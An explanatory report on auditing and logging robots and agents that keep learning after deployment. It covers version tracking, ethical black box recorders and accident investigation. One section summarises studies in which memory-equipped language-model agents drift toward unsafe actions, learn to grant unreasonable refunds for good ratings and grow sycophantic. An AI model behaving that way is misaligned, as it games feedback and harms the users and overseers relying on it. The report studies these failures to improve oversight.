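# Auditing and logging of learning systems whose behaviour changes after deployment

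## How does a deployed system change, and what must an audit of it establish?

An adaptive system is a machine or program whose response to the same situation can change after people start using it. Examples include a factory arm that picks parts better as operators correct it and a home robot that remembers where a resident keeps the towels. In an audit, someone who can check the evidence examines the system against stated criteria. When an auditor examines a robot that has hurt somebody, the robot may no longer behave as it did on the day of the accident, which is rarely a problem with ordinary machinery.

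Most robots now at work probably don't pose the problem of behaviour that changes after deployment. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million and describes most deployed robots as single-purpose units that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars. But developers of more versatile robots have a reason to want them to keep learning after they are sold. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed set of training examples covers all the unfamiliar objects, personal preferences and rare failures that robots meet across many homes, shops and workplaces, and that a robot therefore has to keep improving from its own use.

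### Four sources of changed behaviour

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented accident to show what investigators of care robots would face. An elderly woman lives at home with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and calls for help if she falls or stops moving. One afternoon a neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The paramedics find the robot wandering around, and it has not called anyone. If we add that the robot did call for help after a similar fall a month earlier, then something changed in between, and investigators have four places to look.

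The robot's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, may have changed. Some systems keep adjusting them after installation, either in the network itself or in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a network that is otherwise left unchanged. NVIDIA's *robot retasking in high mix manufacturing with workr labs* describes a factory example from the company Workr. An operator looks at a bin of parts on a tablet and taps any part the vision system has missed. The system adds the correction to its training set and produces an improved model within minutes, on computers at the site. The equivalent in the woman's home would be a fall detector that retrained itself each time she dismissed a false alarm.

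A robot can also change while its weights stay fixed, because it consults a memory or user profile that keeps growing. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) summarises a research system in which AI agents write code for a real robot, run it, refine it based on the result and then deploy it. The agents store their experience in a lasting memory and a library of reusable skills, which guide what they try next. This loop needs no new weights, yet the system reached an average success rate of 91.1% on eight physical handling tasks. For the woman's robot, a stored note that she likes to lie on the carpet after lunch might be enough to silence the alarm.

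Or the manufacturer might have sent an update. Updates used to contain code written by engineers, but newer ones can contain behaviour learned from many robots' data. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that makes AI models for other firms' robots, published an account by one of its partners, Ultra, whose robots pack warehouse orders. People step in when the model makes a mistake, and those interventions provide data for the next model. A correction at one customer's site can therefore change how a robot behaves somewhere else. The woman's robot might have stopped calling because of false alarms in other people's homes.

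The last possibility is that the woman or her home has changed and the robot has not. She may move more slowly since an illness, or a new armchair may hide part of the floor from the camera. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real case from a factory, where a robot lost communication with the test equipment beside it, after which two tablet computers ended up stacked together. The lost connection explains the error without any change in what the robot had learned.

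Learned state means everything stored in the system that experience has changed: weights, adapters, memories, user profiles and tuned settings. It can be stored outside the robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that pooled their experience to improve a shared policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Cloud servers computed the actions and sent them to the robots, so an investigator who impounded one of the robots would not have the policy.

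Some of what a deployed system learns fits only one person or one small group. Other copies of the product will not show the resulting behaviour, so a test laboratory cannot observe it by buying a second robot off the shelf. The research group MIT LIS treats a robot's learning about its own user and the sharing of knowledge among many home robots as interacting parts of one large system. A single robot may well be changed by both.

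### Logs, monitors, explanations and audits

A log is a time-stamped record of events that the system writes while it runs, so that people who were not there have evidence of what happened. One example is the ethical black box, a proposed robot counterpart of the aircraft flight data recorder. A monitor also works during operation. It compares present behaviour with expected behaviour and raises a warning so that somebody will act, ideally before anyone comes to harm. An explanation is an account of why the system did something, and people usually ask for it afterwards. An audit takes place at set intervals or after an incident and draws on logs, monitors and explanations. The auditor may find that the log has gaps, that nobody read the monitor's warnings, or that the explanation does not fit the recorded events.

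In the case of the silent robot, a log could show what the sensors registered when the woman fell. A monitor could have warned her family a week earlier that the fall detector had grown less sensitive. An explanation might identify the remembered habit that led the robot to ignore her. An audit would determine whether the robot met the criteria that its maker or a regulator had set.

Data that a company collects for training may look like a log but lack what an investigator needs. In the 96-robot system, each robot's record of a task went to the servers only after an operator had labelled the task a success or a failure. If a robot broke down midway, the system discarded the partial record. This is sensible for training, because the learning method needs the label, but it removes the record of the moments before a breakdown, which an investigator most wants to see.

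### Which version acted?

Winfield and colleagues organise accident investigation around three questions taken from established practice in fields such as aviation. What happened? Why did it happen, and what does that reveal about weaknesses in the system's design and operation? How can people improve the system so that the accident does not happen again?

An audit of an adaptive system must also establish which version of the system acted. Auditors need to know this before they can explain why it acted, because an explanation based on the wrong version describes a different system. Without knowing the version, engineers may also correct a fault that later learning has already erased, while leaving in place whatever taught the system that fault.

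New versions of a deployed system can follow one another quickly. Wang and colleagues ran 16 two-armed robots for four hours per experiment while a central computer kept training their shared policy and sent out new weights every 50 training steps. The robots fetched the new policy between tasks, so a robot could brew one pot of tea with one set of weights and the next pot with another. During this phase, the team updated only the part of the policy that generates movements and froze the part that interprets images and language, which would leave an investigator with less to compare.

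Robots in the same fleet may also run different versions of a policy at the same time. In the 96-robot experiment, every reply from the cloud carried the version of the policy that had produced it, along with identifiers for the robot's station, the task run and the step. The researchers added these labels to stop a restarted robot from acting on stale commands, but the labels also come close to the record an accident investigator would need. The experiment suggests that tagging each action with a version is practical at the scale of a hundred robots.

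A version label is useful only if someone has kept a copy of the version it refers to. A snapshot is a stored copy of the learned state at one moment, and replay means running a snapshot on recorded inputs to see whether it repeats a past decision. A robot with a growing memory has a new learned state, and so a new version, whenever it stores something, even if its software number stays the same. To tell the four sources of change apart, the auditor therefore needs a dated history of the weights, the memory, the manufacturer's updates and the robot's surroundings. If one of these histories is missing, the auditor can't rule out a change in that source as an explanation for the accident.

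### Which robots adapt today?

The household robots closest to reaching customers seem to change mainly when their makers retrain them. Memo, a home robot from the American company Sunday, was on trial in autumn 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported that it worked in 20 homes it had never seen and folded 1,860 items of clothing over several weeks, without remote control for 99.8% of its working time. Sunday did no extra training for these homes. The learning happens at the company, which advertises "new skills every month" and puts the robot's training into its onboard AI. Sunday also says that reliability gained by retraining on its in-house robots carries over to homes that are new to the model. All of this comes from the company, and the trial covered only one chore.

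Weave's laundry-folding robots are in commercial use in businesses around the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company reports shipping to new customers every week. What the robots learn goes into the weights of Physical Intelligence's shared model. The companies report that adding Weave's data to that model's initial training cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

Household robots that learn continually still look more like research than products. Stony Brook University's *Robots that Learn on the Job* describes a design by Jorge Mendez-Mendez's team that learns both general skills, such as grabbing any object, and specialised ones, such as grabbing a fragile object, and chooses between them in the moment. The team tested it on simple two-dimensional tasks and a benchmark of household activities, but not in real homes. A care robot that adapts to one frail person, as the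 woman's robot might have done, also appears closer to research than to sale.

Companies make bolder claims about learning robots in factories, but the evidence is more mixed. AgiBot's G2 robots are in production use at a Nanchang plant run by the device maker Longcheer, where they move tablets from a conveyor into test equipment. It is unclear how much they adapt there. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) reports the company's claim that its robots, on a pilot line at Longcheer, could acquire new skills within tens of minutes by reinforcement learning, which is learning from trial and reward. In a release the following April, AGIBOT (2026) again claimed that the robots adapt to changing production conditions, but did not state whether their weights change during a shift.

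Longcheer, the customer, gives a more cautious account. Li Long, who runs its robotics business, said in June 2026 that every new application still needs training by algorithm engineers, as Zhang reports. Both statements could be true if the robots learn quickly only when the task is a variation on a familiar one. Li's statement deserves more weight, because a buyer gains little by understating what the robots can do. Zhang also reports that engineers from both sides found and fixed about 60 problems between the first installation in December 2025 and the livestream in June, including sensor errors that had led to collisions. Any of these repairs may have changed the robots' behaviour, though none required the robots to learn anything.

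The robots from Reimagine Robotics, a company founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team, come closest to being shaped by a single crew. Workers show the robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot, according to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026). At a plastics business, the robots tend 3D printers overnight, and the customer's staff later automated the washing, curing and drying of parts. IT Brief Australia calls the deployments early customer trials. An auditor would first have to ask where what the robots learn is stored, which the announcement, as Evertiq relays it, does not specify.

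Published experiments give firmer evidence that learning during use changes behaviour, although AgiBot staff took part in both fleet studies, so neither is independent. On four long tasks, such as making tea and packing shoes, Wang and colleagues recorded an average score of 0.91 after learning in use, against 0.79 for the same method before it. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured that gain on two robots that had contributed nothing to the training data, so an auditor who searched those robots' own histories would not have found the cause of their new behaviour.

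## Why is behaviour learned from one person hard to audit afterwards?

In a hypothetical case that shows the difficulty, a care robot comes to the bedroom door at nine every evening and asks its user, an 84-year-old woman who lives alone, whether she is all right. She is usually reading and waves it away. After two weeks, the robot stops coming. Three weeks later, she falls beside her bed at half past eight in the evening and lies on the floor until a carer arrives the next morning. The robot raises no alarm because the evening check was its only way of noticing a fall.

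Suppose the robot learned in the simplest possible way. It kept one score between 0 and 1 for how welcome the check was, starting at 0.8, and updated it after every visit:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × response

The response counts as 1 if she answers and 0 if she waves the robot away. Once the score falls below 0.2, the robot skips the check. Fourteen dismissals in a row bring the score down to 0.18. After that the robot stops visiting, so it gets no more responses and the score stays at 0.18. A real robot may store the same lesson across millions of weights, but even this one-number version would be hard for an investigator to audit.

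### Looking for the cause

After the fall, the woman's daughter switches the evening check back on, and the woman, now frightened, answers every time. Ten answered visits raise the score to 0.72. An investigator who examines the robot then will find that it checks on its user reliably, because new learning has overwritten the score that had kept it on its charging dock.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots that learn after deployment, describes the process in general terms as two loops. The robot acts in a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, during which its learned state stays fixed. A slow loop, lasting hours to months, computes a new state from the old one and recent experience. With a full list of the woman's responses, the investigator could run the score's arithmetic backwards. That doesn't work for a neural network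 after thousands of training steps, so the investigator would need a saved copy of the network, and even that may not repeat the decision exactly.

A recorder that kept only the last hour before the fall would show nothing wrong with the robot, which sat on its dock with a full battery and working sensors. The cause lies in events on fourteen evenings, the last of them three weeks before the fall, and none of them looked like an incident at the time.

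In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) could trace a change in an agent's behaviour to its cause because they had the whole history. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service by a language-model agent with a memory, and tested its safety every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it worsened sharply at round 60. The records showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Because they tested so often, the researchers had only ten rounds to search. If a technician tests a home robot once a year, an investigator may have to search a year of its interactions.

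A count of the dismissals would not be enough either, because their order also affects the robot's behaviour, which researchers call path dependence. Suppose the woman is in a sociable mood on six evenings out of twenty. If those six come first, the score rises to 0.89 and the fourteen dismissals then lower it to 0.204, just high enough for the robot to keep coming. If the dismissals come first, the robot stops after the fourteenth and never meets her on a sociable evening.

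Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, measured how much the order of training matters in software that forecasts how road users will move. They trained the software on four road layouts in all 24 possible orders, with four learning methods and three repeats of each, making 288 runs. Order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in two measures, the error on the layout just learned and the effect of later learning on earlier layouts. Between 90% and 99% of that effect came from which layout was first, because the software could not learn the layout with the least data when it had no earlier training. After the first stage, order mattered about as much as chance differences between training runs. Traffic forecasting is very different from home care, but if home robots behave similarly, the first days with a new user deserve the most careful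 record.

In theory, the order in which a system learns tasks also affects the results. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) shows that a simplified linear model does better when consecutive tasks are dissimilar than when they are similar.

### When one lesson damages another

The robot could also stop doing the evening check even if no one ever dismissed it. In a neural network, many skills depend on the same weights, so training on one skill can change the others. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

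*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) gives an example from robot control, using vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Ordinary further training on new tasks brought success on those tasks to 93%, but success on tasks the model had learned earlier fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and on six of them it fell to zero. Rehearsing the old tasks during the new training made this drop smaller.

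The amount of forgetting depends heavily on the design. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that LEGION, a robot-learning system that stores what it learns about different tasks in separate components, had an average forgetting score of zero across ten tasks. Another system, with 18 skills, showed 16% forgetting. They also warn that an update can improve a robot's overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety, and they know of no humanoid system that explicitly blocks such updates.

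So in the invented home, the check might have disappeared because the woman taught the robot to fold towels. An investigator who searched the log for dismissals would find none and might blame a faulty sensor. Tests of towel folding would show an improvement.

### A user who changes and several teachers

The woman adapts as well. In the first week she looks up, considers the question and decides that she is fine. By the second week she waves before the robot has finished speaking. Once the visits stop, she may still assume that the robot is looking after her and leave her alarm pendant in a drawer. Because each has adapted to the other, an account of either one alone will miss part of what caused the accident. Reconstructing the accident with her help is also difficult, because she has responded to the robot differently since the fall.

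Hospitals face a similar problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) reviews software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions. Clinicians override more than 90% of warnings about drug interactions, and overrides rise with the number of warnings. One possible remedy is software that learns which warnings each prescriber ignores and stops showing them, much as the invented robot stopped visiting. The evidence for AI-based warning systems comes mostly from single sites, so it is hard to say how often such learning would hide a warning that mattered.

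A dismissal is also ambiguous, because the woman might mean that she is fine tonight or that the robot should never come again. *HABIT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents with memory, treats inferring such defaults as a separate skill. The agent must infer a default from weak evidence spread over a long period, and track where it applies, what the exceptions are, whether it is still valid and whether the user has endorsed it. The invented robot tracked none of these. It also would not have known if the woman had changed her mind, because robots receive no clear signal when a person's preferences change, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

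Other people shaped the robot's behaviour too. The woman's daughter had turned down its voice, so the woman may not always have heard the question. The agency that employs her carers had told the robot to avoid needless interruptions. The manufacturer had set the cut-off at 0.2 and decided that a hand wave should count against the visit. Each choice was reasonable, but each party may know only about its own.

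*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours who help older people will teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a realistic home. The study has no results yet, but its design builds on earlier evidence that people become better at teaching robots over several sessions. The same carer's lessons from March and June may therefore differ in quality, so an auditor would want to know who taught what and when.

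The evidence is also likely to be in different places. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites earlier work showing that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring. The report also lists feedback loops between people and AI among the things that are hard to capture through monitoring. One participant in NIST's workshops asked whether there is any way to trace a harm back to its origin.

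### How much evidence can one home supply?

Testing another copy would not help, because a new robot of the same model would start with a score of 0.8, come to the bedroom door every evening and pass the test. The statistics must come from the woman's own home, and a single home produces data slowly.

Suppose the manufacturer expects a robot to get 1% of its interactions wrong, and an auditor suspects that this one has drifted to 2%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The usual approximation for the number of interactions, n, is:

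n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ is the expected failure rate and p₁ is the rate the auditor wants to detect. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm in a test for a rise only, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, the formula gives about 790 interactions. An exact calculation gives a somewhat higher number, because the approximation is rough when failures are so few.

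| Expected failure rate | Rate to detect | Interactions needed | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 790 | 79 days |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 | over two years |

A manufacturer with 1,000 identical robots would collect 790 interactions in about two hours. One home would need more than two years to collect that many for something that happens once a day, such as the evening check.

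The formula also holds only if the failure rate stays the same while the auditor counts, which may not be true of an adaptive system. If the robot updates itself every week and has ten interactions a day, each version produces only 70 interactions. The smallest rise in the failure rate that the auditor could reliably detect would then be from 1% to roughly 5% or 6%. Pooling several weeks would give a larger sample, but it would mix different versions and could hide a short spell of bad behaviour.

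Large changes are much easier to see. If the robot went from skipping 1% of its evening checks to skipping half of them, three evenings would usually be enough to notice, because it would have an 88% chance of skipping at least one check, compared with 3% for a robot working as expected. The robot in the invented example stopped coming altogether, so anyone who looked at its visits that week could have noticed. Counting failures in one home can show that a behaviour has stopped, but it is nearly useless for detecting that a rare failure has become twice as common.

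### Does learning from use make systems less safe?

The most detailed experiments use language-model agents whose weights stay fixed while their memory grows. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated household. The agents first completed harmless tasks and stored what they had learned. The researchers then gave them a separate set of harmful household instructions and measured how often they acted unsafely. The rate rose for all seven models. It went from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

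Longer prompts alone can disrupt a language model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the memories with the same length of harmless detail in the instructions. In this experiment, where agents kept adding memories as they worked, GPT-4o acted unsafely in 27.9% of cases with memories and 23.4% with the padding. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's figures were 36.8% and 26.8%. Most of the decline in safety therefore seems to come from the content of the memories. According to the team, the memories mostly recorded how to complete tasks and gave little guidance on when to refrain. Safety did not recover over runs of about 800 steps. Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

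Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in a coding agent, which refused 99.4% of harmful requests before three rounds of learning from its own work and 54.4% afterwards. They also wrote 40 test cases in which an agent could see which of its past actions had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely in these cases. Telling the models to treat memories as references and not as rules cut the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. Because the researchers designed the cases to elicit unsafe behaviour, these percentages are weak evidence of how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

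*MemEvoBench* (2026) supports the link with memory. Unsafe behaviour fell substantially when the researchers removed a memory that had already gone wrong. Biased user feedback also made the models less safe, which is the result closest to the dismissed check, where the user's own responses teach the system the wrong lesson.

Learning that changes the weights can reduce safety more gradually. When Shao and colleagues trained language models on tasks the models had generated, safety scores declined step by step. One computer-use agent no longer tended to avoid phishing websites. Extra safety training afterwards raised another model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

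Memory can also make a system too agreeable. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared language models that use a memory system with models that reread the earlier conversation. Across three memory systems and five models, memory increased sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user at the expense of the correct answer. Much of the increase came from condensing the conversation into memories. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored user profiles made several models more agreeable, but not Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it built poor profiles. A care robot with this problem might accept "I'm fine" from someone who is confused or hurt.

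How far these results apply to robots depends on the robot's design. The interference result carries over most directly, because it comes from a robot-control model. The memory results should apply to a robot that plans its actions using a language model with a memory, since the mechanism is the same. The exact percentages probably don't carry over, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and a physical robot may have separate safety controls that limit the harm from a bad plan. The sycophancy results cover what a robot says and believes about its user, but don't measure physical behaviour such as how firmly it grips her arm.

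There is less direct evidence about physical robots that adapt to one person. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) suspect that research on human–robot interaction studies possible benefits more often than risks. They also argue that a robot's mistakes about its user can become entrenched, and that such harms can build up over long relationships. A user study in *Text2Interaction* (2024) is an example of the focus on benefits. Of 18 participants who received a screwdriver from a robot, 94% preferred the version that took account of personal preferences. The robot kept a safety shield throughout, and the reported results concern what people liked, so they can't show whether months of adaptation would make a robot less safe.

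### What if the learned state is a few readable settings?

Much personalisation is simpler than the experiments above suggest. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, in which the user adjusts a mostly fixed set of options, from personalisation, in which the robot infers a lasting picture of the user. An auditor can read a list of options, and even inferred preferences can be put in a readable form. For example, *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes an assistive robot for people with paralysis that turns their spoken or written feedback into decision trees, which are branching rules that a person can follow.

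A setting can also limit how much force a robot applies. Nguyen and colleagues describe GentleHumanoid, a controller that takes a force limit between 5 and 15 newtons as an input. At 5 newtons the robot can hold a balloon, and at 15 it can help someone stand up. A wrong value could hurt somebody, but an auditor can see it and a technician can change it without retraining.

Other designs restrict what a preference can affect. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), the robot personalises only the choices that its planning constraints leave open. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a robot that keeps its long-term memory in text files and dated notes. The stored text cannot control the motors directly, and separate software on the robot runs the safety checks.

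This is a good argument that auditing is easy when the settings include everything that experience has changed, somebody has kept a dated history of them, and a reader can predict their effects. The invented robot could meet all these conditions. Its learned state is one number, and an auditor could use a dated list of scores and responses to explain the missed check in minutes. But the list would not have brought her help that evening, because the manufacturer had let a preference switch off a safety function, which is a function whose failure raises the risk of injury.

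A preference is harder to audit when it has to be trained into a model's weights. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current vision-language-action models follow personal preferences about how to carry out a task. The models struggled to follow a preference given only as an instruction, but could learn it through further training on demonstrations. If a manufacturer relies on such training, an auditor will have no separate setting to read.

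Auditors can also miss faults when memories are stored as readable text. In the household experiment by Zhao and colleagues, text memories that came only from harmless tasks made every model less safe. An auditor could read every entry, find nothing to object to and pass the system. Finding the fault required running the agents on dangerous requests with those memories in place.

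## What should a robot's flight recorder store, and what does it miss?

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed an ethical black box for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and "relevant internal status data", much like an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wrote that the law should require such a recorder in all robots and some AI systems.

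*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) pointed out that researchers still had to work out what a robot's flight recorder should save, how often, over what period and how to keep the data private. Draft 0.1 of an open standard, free for anyone to read and use, gave a more detailed answer in May 2022. It covers social robots, by which its designers mean any robot that works among people. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, called the draft incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format. By then RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, had built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

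### What the draft records

Data flow only from the robot's controller to the recorder. Winfield explained in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that the recorder must not interfere with the robot's operation. If it could interfere, investigators would have to ask whether the recorder had contributed to an accident.

The file begins with one metadata record, which identifies the robot, and one index record, which gives the dates and times the data cover. The rest is a series of robot-data records arranged as a ring. When the ring is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. Every record has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the record's contents. A checksum reveals accidental damage but gives little protection against someone who alters a record and computes a new checksum.

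A manufacturer chooses from a menu of fields to suit its robot. The menu includes battery level, motor positions, touch and infrared sensors, sound clips, still pictures, the state of the Wi-Fi connection, and the text of commands to the robot and of its replies. The suggested rate is one record every two seconds for movements and short-range sensors, and one picture every ten seconds or less often. Commands go into the log whenever they occur.

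Two seconds between records is a long gap if a robot hits somebody. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel two metres in that time, and an arm could strike and pull back without the recorder capturing either movement. Aircraft recorders save their key measurements several times a second. The draft's rates are only defaults, so a manufacturer could record faster.

An optional decision field comes closest to recording why the robot acted. It holds a four-character code for the robot's next action and, if the maker wishes, a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". Each manufacturer or operator decides what its codes mean, so an investigator would need that company's list to read them.

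### Would it catch a learned change?

An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event data recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield and colleagues. Both overwrite their oldest data. This does little harm in aviation, because an aircraft's controls normally respond the same way from month to month, and engineers log any changes in the maintenance records. The recorder therefore only has to cover the flight. A robot that learns can change its own behaviour without a maintenance entry, so a recorder modelled on the aircraft's would lack this history of changes.

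Even a 25-hour ring buffer on the care robot that stopped making its evening check would have overwritten the dismissals long before the fall. Someone would also have to stop the recorder in time. If the daughter left the robot running for two days after the fall, the buffer would overwrite that evening too.

The main obstacle to a longer ring is the woman's privacy, not memory. If the ring covered the five weeks from the first dismissal to the fall, the recorder would hold five weeks of pictures from inside her home. The example record in the draft takes about 250 characters, so one record every two seconds comes to about 11 megabytes a day, or less than 400 megabytes over the five weeks. Pictures take much more. At the 307,200 bytes used in the draft's example, one picture every ten seconds adds about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 93 gigabytes over the five weeks. The draft writes pictures as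 hexadecimal text, which doubles the figure, but even that would fit on a memory card.

A manufacturer could avoid most of this by keeping a separate list of the events the robot learns from and never overwriting it. For the evening check, one 250-character entry per visit would take up about 90 kilobytes a year. A robot that trains a neural network on video would need far more space, because the list would have to include the video itself.

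The draft also keeps no history of the robot's identity, because each file has only one metadata record. An update must either replace the old version number or leave an outdated one in place. Winfield's 2021 prototype required every recorder to name the robot's type, version and serial number, but the 2022 draft made the version and serial numbers optional. Making them compulsory again would help after a manufacturer's update, but not with the evening check, because that robot ran the same software throughout.

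No standard field holds the learned state. The phrase "relevant internal status data" in the 2017 proposal is broad enough to include it, but the draft's list covers internal data such as the battery, the Wi-Fi connection and the latest decision. The list has no field for even the care robot's single score.

The decision field might fill the gap in simple cases. An entry such as "evening check skipped, user dismisses visits" would have given the investigator almost the whole explanation. But the programmer would have had to think to log a decision to do nothing, which is easy to overlook when the field is meant for the robot's next action. A robot controlled by a large neural network may have no such reason available to log.

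The draft lets manufacturers define their own fields, and one of these could hold a model identifier. The identifier would belong in the robot-data records, where each action has a time, and not in the single metadata record. Similarly, in the 96-robot experiment, each reply from the cloud carried the version of the policy that produced it. If a robot's memory keeps growing, the identifier could be a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the robot's weights and memories, so it changes whenever they do. A fingerprint would show when the learned state changed, as long as the ring still held the records from that time. To find out what the change did, the investigator would also need a snapshot of the state.

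Private fields reduce the benefit of a standard, because an investigator who has learned to read one company's identifier may not understand another's. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard that requires event recorders for accident investigators but defines their functions only in general terms. The paper lists continually learning systems among those that may be very hard to make transparent.

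### Combining the log with other evidence

Even a complete log would need interpretation. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, argue that the recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation in which people weigh its data against accounts from witnesses and experts. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues show how this could work by continuing their invented case of the silent robot and the woman on the floor, whom they call Rose.

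Rose remembers that she climbed on a chair to reach a kitchen cupboard and slipped. She had forgotten to put on the bracelet that calls for help, and after the fall she was too weak to make herself heard by a robot more than two metres away. The recorder holds the previous 24 hours of data, including the positions of the robot and the people in the flat. It has no entry for her fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the home's sensors, including around the time she fell. The camera and other navigation sensors were producing faulty data. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection several times, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

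The log also doesn't show why the sensors were faulty. The investigators learn that from the cleaner, who wiped the whole robot with disinfectant every week on the retirement complex's instructions. The damage had presumably built up over much longer than 24 hours, and the investigators can identify it because the cleaner remembers the cleaning and can describe it. Learned habits also build up slowly, but the user may be the only witness and may not realise that she was teaching the robot anything.

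The investigators connect the facts using why-because analysis, a method that Ladkin and colleagues developed for complex systems of people and machines. They first establish the facts, checking testimony against physical evidence where possible. Then they list the events that contributed to the accident, along with "unevents", which are things that should have happened but didn't. They put the accident at the top of a graph and add its causes beneath it, then the causes of those causes. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If it would, the earlier event was not a causal factor.

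Rose's graph has two accidents at the top, because her fall and the robot's failure to call for help had different causes. The robot had no part in the fall. It did not call for help because it was too far away to hear her, its own sensors were damaged, the home's sensors could not reach it and she was not wearing the bracelet. Wearing the bracelet would not have helped, since its signal also went through the hub. Even if the robot had detected the fall, it could not have called anyone, because its calls relied on the same connection. The investigators' top recommendation is therefore a backup link through the mobile phone network. They also recommend that the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose.

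Why-because analysis is harder to apply when the cause is gradual learning. Suppose an investigator tests each of the fourteen dismissals that ended the evening check. If the woman had answered on any one of those evenings and waved the robot away on the others, it would have stopped coming one to four evenings later than it did, still more than two weeks before she fell. Each dismissal therefore fails the test on its own, although together they caused the robot to stop.

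The robot's score passes the test. If it had been above 0.2 on the evening of the fall, the robot would have come to the bedroom door at nine and found her on the floor half an hour after she fell. The investigator could also enter the fourteen dismissals in the graph as a single process, but would first have to know that the robot had added them up. Either way, the investigator needs information about the learned state that the draft's standard fields do not provide.

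### What staged accidents have tested

RoboTIPS tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers and then asking investigators to explain them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for the first of these, which involved a care robot in a studio flat. The team expected the recorder to hold smart-home sensor data, the robot's video, voice recordings and internal data such as the robot's estimate of its user's condition. The researchers also worked online while the pandemic kept the laboratory closed. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes how they asked people to play witnesses to an accident near a robot that might have malfunctioned, and to speculate about what had happened.

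The team staged a pilot of the care-robot accident in April 2022, with laboratory colleagues as the cast and a Pepper humanoid as the robot. The full version followed in July with five volunteers. Each time, two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the log and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS (2025) notes that the robot followed a predefined behaviour in July, so the investigators did not have to account for anything it had learned.

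A second case, in June 2023, came closer to changed behaviour. A young girl's attachment to a robotic dog became a source of stress for her, partly because a software virus altered how the dog behaved. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the events. The investigators used testimony and the recorder's data to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour. A virus changes a robot after sale, but it is a foreign program that an investigator can recognise as a fault, whereas a learned habit comes from the robot working as its maker intended.

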